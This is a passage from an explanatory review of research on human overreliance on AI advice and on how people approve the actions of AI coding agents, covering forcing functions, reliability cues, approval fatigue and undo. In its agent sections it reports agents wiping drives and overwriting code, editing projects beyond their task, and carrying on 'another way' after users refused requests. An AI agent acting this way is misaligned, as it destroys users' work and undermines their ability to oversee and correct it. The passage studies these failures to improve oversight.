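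Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its answer and explanation at once, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In the remaining designs, called forcing functions, participants either decided first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the AI's answer, or had to click to see it. The table covers the first step, finding the ingredient to remove.

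| | No AI | Answer shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions cut overreliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong. But people who worked without the AI did much better on those questions. Across all the questions, the forcing functions made almost no difference, because people also followed the AI less when it was right, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out.

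A rough calculation shows how much less. Since the AI was right on 75% of the questions, the averages imply that people found the right ingredient on about 72% of those when they saw the answer at once and on about 67% with a forcing function. The sensitivity of each group is then

$$d'_{\text{at once}} = z(0.36) - z(0.28) \approx 0.22$$

$$d'_{\text{forcing}} = z(0.52) - z(0.33) \approx 0.49$$

By this estimate, forcing made people more willing to reject advice and somewhat better at telling good advice from bad. That would be more than Reviewer B's warning achieved, but the averages are too imprecise to rule out chance.

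The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a 30-second wait. The note about the AI's confidence made no significant difference either.

Buçinca and colleagues also reported that people disliked the designs that worked best. Later papers often repeat this trade-off, though the study's direct comparison supports only a weaker claim. Participants found the forcing functions more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but they did not trust or like them significantly less, and they found the task no harder. The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. Participants who trusted and liked the system less did better when it was wrong, but a suspicious person would probably give low ratings and catch more errors with any design.

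The researchers also worried that forcing functions mainly help people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, those people's success at the complete task, choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement, rose from 2% to 11%, while everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%. But the two groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient.

Forcing functions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of whether psychiatric patients posed a risk of violence.

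### Questioning the AI's plan

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) observes that most experiments on overreliance have used multiple-choice decisions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on longer work. Their 214 online participants each reviewed five pieces of AI writing: a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a set of council minutes and a news summary. Each piece came with the AI's plan, a list of the steps it had followed. The researchers had planted errors in three of the plans (a wrong step, a missing step and irrelevant steps), and the errors carried over into those drafts.

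Participants first judged how ready the work was to use. One group then just clicked "Proceed". The assumptions group chose a step in the plan and said what the AI had assumed in taking it, by picking from a list or writing their own answer. The what-if group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A fourth group answered both kinds of question. Everyone then wrote feedback on the draft, and the researchers checked whether it identified the planted error or, if there was none, correctly said so.

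In the raw results, the assumptions group had the lowest overreliance and underreliance. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that this prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load". But the group's overreliance was significantly lower only than the what-if group's, which was the highest (p = 0.008). None of the prompts did significantly better than having no prompt, so the data could also mean that the what-if question increased overreliance.

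An analysis in the paper's appendix conflicts more directly with the conclusion. It estimates how often each group gave accurate feedback, after adjusting for differences between people and between tasks.

| Prompt | People | Rank by raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 1st | 33% |
| Both | 59 | 2nd | 42% |
| None | 60 | 3rd | 52% |
| What-if | 50 | 4th | 58% |

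The adjustment reverses the order. In the model, the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions prompt were 0.45 times the odds with no prompt (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75). Yet the paper describes the two analyses as consistent, and at one point it presents the lower odds of accurate feedback as fewer mistakes.

The researchers may have coded mistakes as the model's outcome, although they describe it as accurate answers. The task results also look reversed, because people were less accurate on the three tasks with planted errors in the raw data but more accurate on them in the model. If the coding was reversed, naming assumptions more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback; otherwise, it cut them by more than half. The paper mentions no reversal, so this is a guess, and until the researchers resolve the conflict, the experiment is poor evidence for either conclusion.

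Uneven dropout is another problem. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, but 60 people finished in the group without a prompt and only 45 in the group with the assumptions prompt. If impatient people quit because of the prompt, those who stayed may already have been more careful reviewers.

The researchers' interviews with 12 other people suggest how such a prompt could help. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. The assumptions question led them back to a step in the plan, where they noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that wasn't in the source material. Others opened source material they had skipped. The what-if question helped some people see which steps mattered, but one said it "interrupted my thought process".

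GPT-4o wrote the lists of assumptions that participants chose from, and such a list can leave out the assumption that matters. An open question avoids this problem but takes more effort.

### A traffic light from other models

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested reliability cues on doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians, all trained in using AI, worked through six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

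The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to also see two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, meant to set general expectations. The other was a rating of the recommendation for that case, shown as a number and a traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings from three models from different families.

Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Planted errors had lowered trained physicians' scores by 14.0 points in Qazi's 2025 trial, so a 7.6-point gain would be well worth having, but the interval also includes gains too small to matter much.

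The 7.6 points are an average over right and wrong recommendations, and a physician could gain them in two ways. She could reread the case whenever the light was red and work out what was wrong. Or she could reject every recommendation with a red light and accept every one with a green light, which would only shift her reliance from ChatGPT to three other models.

Shifting some reliance to a second machine can be reasonable. Suppose 10 drafts in 100 are wrong, and the light turns red for 8 of those and for 9 of the 90 good ones. Nearly half of the 17 red drafts are then wrong, compared with 2.4% of the 83 green ones. If a check finds 70% of errors and each missed error wastes an hour, a red draft is worth up to about 20 minutes of checking, but a green one only about one minute. A doctor who divides her time this way still judges the drafts, and she knows better which ones need careful checking.

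The two wrong drafts with green lights are the weak point, because the doctor will probably check them less than she would have without any light, and other models have already missed their errors. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may well miss the same errors. In Kaliutau's audit of AI judges, rewording the surrounding text made all four models approve more of the altered claims.

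A trial could measure how much judgment the light replaces by making the light wrong on some cases. If physicians missed more errors under a false green light than with no light, the light would have replaced some of their own checking. It would also help to test the two cues separately. The benchmark score describes the model's performance on other questions. Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a high score would have given the physicians a misleading idea of the model's accuracy on the cases in front of them.

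### Making the writer contribute

Arnold and Kim (2025), in *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, propose writing tools that need the person's input all the way through. To describe how much a tool requires, they define an *amplification ratio*:

$$\text{amplification ratio} = \frac{\text{entropy of the system's output}}{\text{entropy of the user's input}}$$

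Entropy measures information in bits. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, a choice among four equally likely options carries two, and an easily predicted choice carries almost none.

Suppose a 60-word reply to a patient contains 180 bits, or three per word. A doctor who accepts or rejects it with a single click contributes at most one bit, so the ratio of the reply's bits to hers is at least 180. Suppose instead that the software offers three short phrases at a time, and she picks one or types her own. If she makes 30 choices and all four options are equally likely each time, she contributes two bits per choice, or 60 in total, and the ratio is 3.

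Her habits matter as much as the design, because the interface can let her contribute a lot but can't make her choices less predictable. If she accepts 95% of drafts, each click carries only about 0.29 bits, and the ratio rises above 600. If she always taps the first phrase offered, her 30 taps carry almost no information either. Arnold and Kim acknowledge that people could accept the suggestions rapidly and uncritically.

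Arnold and Kim illustrate what they hope the design will do with an imagined Wikipedia editor called Alex. She asks for a more engaging introduction to an article about a book, and the software offers her "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking". She dislikes all three, realises that her own request led to the exaggeration, and reads the rest of the article to find out what is interesting about the book. If the software had given her a finished draft, she might have let "groundbreaking" through. Arnold and Kim have tried the design only informally, and they found it unhelpful for large revisions because it draws attention to one phrase at a time.

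Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested a requirement that applies only at the start of writing. They asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week using four summaries of evidence. One group had no AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot throughout. A third group began with an assistant in a teaching mode, which would write text only after they had stated a position and at least one supporting claim. A fourth group had the same assistant, but it would write text once they had waited as long as someone in the third group had, whatever they had written by then.

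Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same evidence, without AI help. Four misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

| | No AI | Chatbot from the start | Unlocked by writing | Unlocked by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Share of essay copied from AI | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

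Stating a position first did not significantly improve people's ability to find the flawed passages. In all four groups, between 62% and 66% of judgments were right. When people in the third group found a flaw, they identified its type more often than chatbot users did (90% against 78%). With missed flaws included, the third group identified the type of 44% of the flaws and chatbot users 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

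They did judge the passages nearly five minutes faster than chatbot users, which roughly made up for the extra time they had spent writing. Su and colleagues suggest that early thinking gave these participants a better basis for judging AI text later. The group without AI is a problem for this explanation, because they had done all of the writing themselves yet took 21 minutes.

A simple delay reduced copying from the AI about as much as the writing requirement did. But the researchers recruited the delayed group separately. Also, 34 of its 94 members never gained access to text generation before submitting their essays, 14 because of a software fault, so some may have copied less because less AI text was available to them.

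### Friction on good drafts

All these steps also slow down work that was already fine. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people wrote paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One made users draft their own answer before it replied, another answered only with questions, and a third showed its answer only while the user held down four keys with both hands. All six made writing slower than an ordinary chatbot did and, on average, slower than writing without AI.

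Some of that extra effort went into getting around the interface. One chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words and returned about half as many. A participant complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". A word count doesn't show whether any thought went into a prompt, and another participant met the minimum by padding requests with strings of repeated letters, while a third pasted in the model's earlier output.

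However, people felt more ownership of what they wrote with all six interfaces. After using the chatbot that only asked questions, they recalled about twice as much of their own text as after using the ordinary chatbot. Chen and Gero planted no errors, so their experiment can't show whether the friction improved checking. The tasks were also very short, and each participant had to learn six unfamiliar interfaces in one session.

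People may not mind the effort on work they want to do themselves. *Stop Writing for Me* (2026) describes a tool that asks actors questions and refuses to write for them. The actors reported less mental burden and more motivation when using it. A doctor with 40 messages to answer is unlikely to welcome such questions.

The waiting time per error avoided depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a hospital adds a 30-second wait to each of 100 drafts, 5 of them wrong, and overreliance falls by 16 percentage points, as it did with Buçinca's forcing functions. The doctors wait 50 minutes in total and let through 0.8 fewer errors, or about an hour of waiting per error avoided. If only one draft in 100 is wrong, the wait per error avoided rises to more than five hours.

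Pausing only on selected drafts would take much less time. If the software in the traffic-light example paused only on the 17 drafts with a red light, the pauses would take under seven minutes for each error avoided. A hospital could instead set the software to pause on subjects where mistakes do the most harm, such as fasting before surgery. The risk is that doctors come to assume somebody has already checked any draft that appears without a pause.

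Whether people should decide before seeing the AI's answer may also depend on how much time they have. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to a language model helped people's critical thinking when they were short of time, but could impair it when they had enough. Making a hurried doctor decide first might therefore worsen her answers.

Friction takes time, and it may also make people reject more good work. Buçinca's experiment suggests a small effect of this kind, an estimated increase of about five rejections per 100 pieces of good advice. In Ghosh's raw results, by contrast, underreliance was highest among people without a prompt, though the difference wasn't significant. These experiments don't establish whether friction has this effect, and an average score like Qazi's can't, because a gain on the wrong recommendations can hide a smaller loss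 on the right ones.

### After the first session

Participants in Buçinca's study finished in about 15 minutes, and those in the studies by Ghosh, by Su, and by Chen and Gero took about an hour. A doctor who answers messages every day would see the same prompt thousands of times, and she might soon click the first assumption on the list without reading it. Psychologists call this fading response *habituation*.

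Research on exercise gives a rough idea of whether prompts lose their effect over time. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) reports a 28-day study of 31 people, some of whom received AI-based encouragement in their fitness training. The encouragement sustained their performance for all four weeks, but their rate of improvement levelled off after two, and they described getting used to it. Habituation was therefore only partial. Forcing functions may fare worse, because the participants presumably wanted to get fitter, whereas a forcing function delays a doctor who is trying to get through her inbox.

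Repeating a question could also have the opposite effect, if people get into the habit of asking it themselves. In *Stop Writing for Me*, participants said that they still recalled the tool's questions or came up with similar ones after the tool was taken away. Their average rating was 4.87 on a seven-point scale, only a little above the middle, and it was based on their own reports of their thinking rather than on observed behavior.

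Teaching people to check would avoid slowing down every draft. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) compared 76 French pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop on language models with 40 who had not. Two days after the workshop, the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. For each problem they could use a suggested prompt or write their own, and half of the suggestions left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, while those who had not accepted 66.7%. The workshop group also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts, 74.4% compared with 79.2%.

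The drop was larger for the poor prompts, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the workshop may partly have made pupils more reluctant to accept any suggestion. More encouragingly, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time after accepting a poor prompt, about twice as often as the other pupils. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Two days is also too short to show whether a habit lasts, and Clerc and colleagues call for longer studies.

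A hospital could use its own drafting tool to test whether a prompt to check drafts keeps working over time. It would plant a few errors in the drafts in the first week and a few more in the eighth. If doctors caught as many errors in the eighth week as in the first, without rejecting more good drafts, the prompt would still be working after weeks of ordinary use. Doctors might stay alert because they knew about the planted errors, so the hospital would need a second group with the same errors and no prompt. The result would also matter for software that asks people for permission to act, since the same request may appear many times in an hour.

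## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by running commands, changing files or sending messages. Before some of these actions, it shows an *approval prompt*, which asks the user to permit that specific action. A doctor reviewing a drafted reply can read the whole reply, but someone answering an approval prompt sees a command that hasn't had its effects yet, and may see many such commands in an hour. Most of the research so far concerns coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run software for programmers.

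### What a "yes" covers

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from Codex. The user had asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. Codex then asked to run a line of code that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, replaces the word using a program called sed, and searches the file to display the result. One option was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". The "-i" makes sed change the file directly.

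To judge this request, the user has to find the one part of the line that changes anything and notice the two dots in the file path, which mean that the file is outside the project folder. The command replaces every "hello" in the file, but the prompt doesn't show the lines that will change, so she has to remember where else the word occurs. Shorter commands can show even less. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

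When an AI agent asks to run a shell command (a typed instruction that controls a computer), an ordinary "yes" approves only that command, but "don't ask again for sed -i" approves every later edit made with that program, to any file the agent can reach. A rule that covered only the exact command would be safer but useless, since the agent will probably never write the same one again. Broad permissions are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users have either turned off permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

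The scope of a refusal can be just as unclear. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a programmer who had refused several requests from Codex. The agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the programmer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Agents are designed to look for alternatives, which helps if the user objected only to a particular command. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

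An agent can also do unwanted work while staying within its permissions. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others too.

### What 290 damage reports reveal

Zhong and colleagues collected public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 158 of the 290 reports, the agent did harm, such as wiping a drive or overwriting source code. The others described attacks that someone had demonstrated or weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

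Missing or poorly informed user review contributed to the problems in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, for example by switching on "YOLO mode" (you only live once). In 31, an approval prompt had given the user too little information to judge the action. A few reports fall into both groups.

So in most of the 105 cases, the user had not reviewed the agent's action at all. Zhong and colleagues argue that bad prompts are part of the cause here too, because people turn prompts off rather than answer hundreds of them in a session. That seems likely, though public reports can't establish how many users had that reason. They also can't show how often prompts prevent damage, since few people report a command they refused. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports and failures in the software that runs its commands contributed to 218, so failures of user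 review were the least common of the three causes.

### Approval by habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention as approval prompts repeat, until they approve by habit. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't establish fatigue, because most of the commands are presumably safe.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A model that automatically reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

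Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had none of their own files at risk. The fall from 17% to 5% may be partly due to differences between people, if those who click through prompts quickly also see more of them. The results don't include how many safe commands the check would have blocked, so readers can't calculate its sensitivity (d′).

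Still, the testers refused only six dangerous commands that the automated check had allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who read prompts as these testers did would add very little to such a check, and they would have to answer every prompt.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reading the code afterwards won't always reveal what they missed, because an action such as opening a file of passwords may leave no trace in it. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions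 without close review more often than the others. Knowing about the danger evidently didn't make them check, though the difference may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. These are self-reports, so the true level of attention is probably lower.

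Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval is not evidence of preference. This matters because some researchers want agents to learn from past decisions when they can stop asking for approval. A programmer who approves 40 file edits in the hour before a deadline may have read none of them. Software that treated those approvals as her preference would give the agent permanent permission based on edits she may not have read.

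### Showing the consequence of an action

People may approve bad requests because the prompt gives them too little information. To test whether better information helps, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests from an agent handling email, documents or purchases. Half of the requests were legitimate. The other half would have broken a restriction the user had set at the start, though they often looked harmless on their own.

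Each volunteer used one of four approval screens. The simplest showed a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but showed the user's restriction at the top. Just above the buttons, it also showed a statement of the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps, with links to the steps that supported it. The volunteer then decided whether that effect was allowed.

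| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 |
| With instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 |
| Organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 |

The last column gives sensitivity, counting a refused unsafe request as a hit. Unlike the warning to Reviewer B, each fuller screen raised sensitivity, so people seem to have become better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. They also became more willing to refuse, with the threshold falling from 0.75 on the first screen to 0.19 on the last. With 20 people per screen, chance could explain some of the gain in sensitivity, but probably not the whole drop in unsafe approvals.

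Most of that drop came from adding facts. The advantage of organising them by consequence is much less certain. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the screen organised by consequence than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People also decided about five seconds faster, which suggests that the screen made it somewhat easier to put the facts together.

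In ordinary use, far fewer than half of an agent's requests would be unsafe. If one in 100 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, replacing the short description with the consequence screen would take about 28 extra minutes per 100 requests and prevent 0.31 unsafe approvals. Preventing one unsafe approval would therefore take about an hour and a half of extra reading and lead to about 19 needless refusals. That is worthwhile for bank transfers but far too much for renaming files. Judging by Anthropic's testers, people wouldn't keep reading that carefully.

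The volunteers also saw only correct statements of the consequence. The software that would have to produce these statements recognised 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could itself cause automation bias, and propose testing people with faulty summaries.

### Rules written in advance

People could avoid most prompts by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Ting Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study, meaning that the analysis plan was publicly recorded before the main data collection. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls overreach,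 and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions and announcing online that the user was travelling.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and opening private information. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never".

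| | Every action approved by the user | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added 19 of the 35 people in the rules group later, without random assignment. In the initial randomised sample, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points.

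Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules left the decision to them at a prompt. Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

It's harder to explain why they approved so many. People who chose "never" saw no prompts for those actions, so the prompts went to the more permissive participants, which would push up the approval rate. That can't be the whole explanation, because counting every overreaching action, including those that a "never" rule blocked, 60% went ahead in this group and 40% in the group that approved each action. Perhaps people who have just written rules assume that any action they're still asked to approve is within bounds, but Yan's experiment wasn't designed to test this.

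Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the case-by-case group approved. Yan's measure counts this approval as a failure of protection even if the person wanted the call. However, the rules group had the highest approval rate for all seven actions, including reading private messages, which 74% of those prompted in that group approved, compared with 35% in the case-by-case group.

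"Never" rules stopped all 31 overreaching actions they covered, but also 11 necessary ones. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked only overreach on this particular day, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known this in advance, and a rule covering all private information is a big commitment.

Narrower rules might be easier to decide on. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to one person, the software could propose a rule for that recipient and let the user confirm it. The confirmation is essential given Salerno's point about repeated approvals, but it adds another prompt.

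### Taking part while the agent works

A person can also follow the work as it happens. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that later steps depend on. At each pause it shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills, with a short explanation. One formula can fill 500 cells, so checking the formula is much quicker than checking the results.

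The user can ask about a step or correct it without repeating the whole request. If the correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them on a separate branch and keeps the original so that the user can compare the two. In the DELEGATE-52 tests, damage built up over a series of unchecked edits, which is a good reason to want checks of this kind along the way.

Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, completed one financial task with PISTA and another with the same agent without these features. That version made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

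| Average per session | PISTA | Baseline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Issues detected | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Prompts written | 3.18 | 4.00 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |

Participants found PISTA more helpful, felt more in control and later explained the agent's actions in more detail. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review afterwards is not enough.

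The experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. The finished spreadsheets were hardly better, and nearly half of the requirements remained unmet in both conditions. The difference in issues detected was about one for every three sessions, and that count includes issues the software pointed out. Nobody planted errors, so the share that people caught is unknown. More importantly, the experiment didn't compare PISTA with an improved review. PISTA gave users formulas and explanations as well as pauses, and the benefit may have come from the formulas. A fairer test would show everyone the same formulas, step by step for half the participants and all together at the end for the others.

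Taking part also requires the person to be present whenever the agent pauses. Twelve pauses of 20 seconds add up to only four minutes, but she can't leave the agent to work alone for an afternoon. Sabouri and colleagues measured effort by the number and length of prompts, not by time, and they acknowledge that participation could become so burdensome that it defeats the purpose of having an agent. Participation may also make people complacent. One participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", and considered this an advantage.

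Editing the agent's plan takes less time. Before starting, PISTA lists its planned steps and the decisions the user might care about, such as how to treat missing values, and the user can change the list. People seem to engage with plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan describes the work at a level where the user is likely to have an opinion, and it doesn't reappear every few seconds. But many of those rejections may only mean that the user wanted something different, so they don't show that people notice when a plan is wrong.

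*Plan-Then-Execute* (He and colleagues, 2025) examined this with 248 people who used agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agents worked well when the plan was good and users helped carry it out where necessary. But plans that only seemed plausible easily misled people into trusting the agent. Approving a plan and then walking away carries this risk, and the questions about a plan's assumptions that Ghosh and colleagues tested have not yet been shown to remove it.

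### When undo can replace approval

If software can completely reverse an agent's action, the user may not need to approve it first. She can let the agent work and reject the result if she doesn't want it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
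|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act without asking |
| R1 | Restoring the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify the user |
| R2 | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Help from a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Never act without explicit permission |

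An action can be exactly undone only if someone saved the earlier state in full, the person or agent undoing the action has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Few actions meet all three conditions. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help list tools that agents use, and put 31 of them in class R1. Sufi later reviewed a sample that included all 31 and rated only two tools in the whole sample R1. The drop suggests that "you can undo it" quickly becomes doubtful when someone asks who might have seen the change, although the review wasn't an independent check, since Sufi mostly approved an AI's suggested ratings in batches.

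Undo can also destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both changes. A more careful method, which compared the versions and reversed only the agent's change, kept the second writer's. When both changes affected the same line, that method stopped and left the file for a person to sort out.

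A filesystem can make undo more dependable by keeping an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built one called YoloFS and tested it with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as deleting source files. After each command, YoloFS showed the agent which files had changed. In eight tasks the agent detected the damage and reversed it. In the other three it treated the changes as normal, but a user could still have rejected them because the real files were intact. Without YoloFS, Claude Code prevented the damage in only one task.

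No people took part in that test. At the end of a long session, a user faces a list of changed files, which has all the problems of a large diff. The three remaining cases were the ones in which the damage looked like part of the job. In one, a script had copied a program to a new folder and deleted the original. Undo helps only if somebody notices the damage in time. Users discovered the harm only later in about one in ten of the 290 reports where the timing was known.

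Restoring a saved copy can't reverse some effects of an agent's actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that "reverting a local file does not retract a release." Similarly, a password can't be made secret again once a stranger has read it. A second action can sometimes make up for the first, such as a correction sent after a mistaken notice, but *Task-State Governance* (2026) warns against presenting this as undo and proposes a rollback screen that marks whatever the software can't reverse. Among the damage reports where the chance of recovery was known, 40% described a loss that was partly or wholly permanent.

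Delaying an action can keep it reversible for a little longer. If a hospital's software held each reply for five minutes before sending it, a doctor who remembered the patient's aching eye during those five minutes could still cancel the reply. Once the patient has read it and gone swimming, the doctor can only send another message.

A person still has to judge irreversible actions before the agent takes them. YoloFS asks the user before an agent opens a sensitive file, and it names the file instead of displaying a command. On 112 routine tasks, it needed 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, though Codex also needed only 0.4. Fewer prompts should leave people less tired, but Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands they met early in a session, before 50 prompts had tired them. A prompt for an irreversible action therefore also has to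 state plainly what will happen and what can't be undone.
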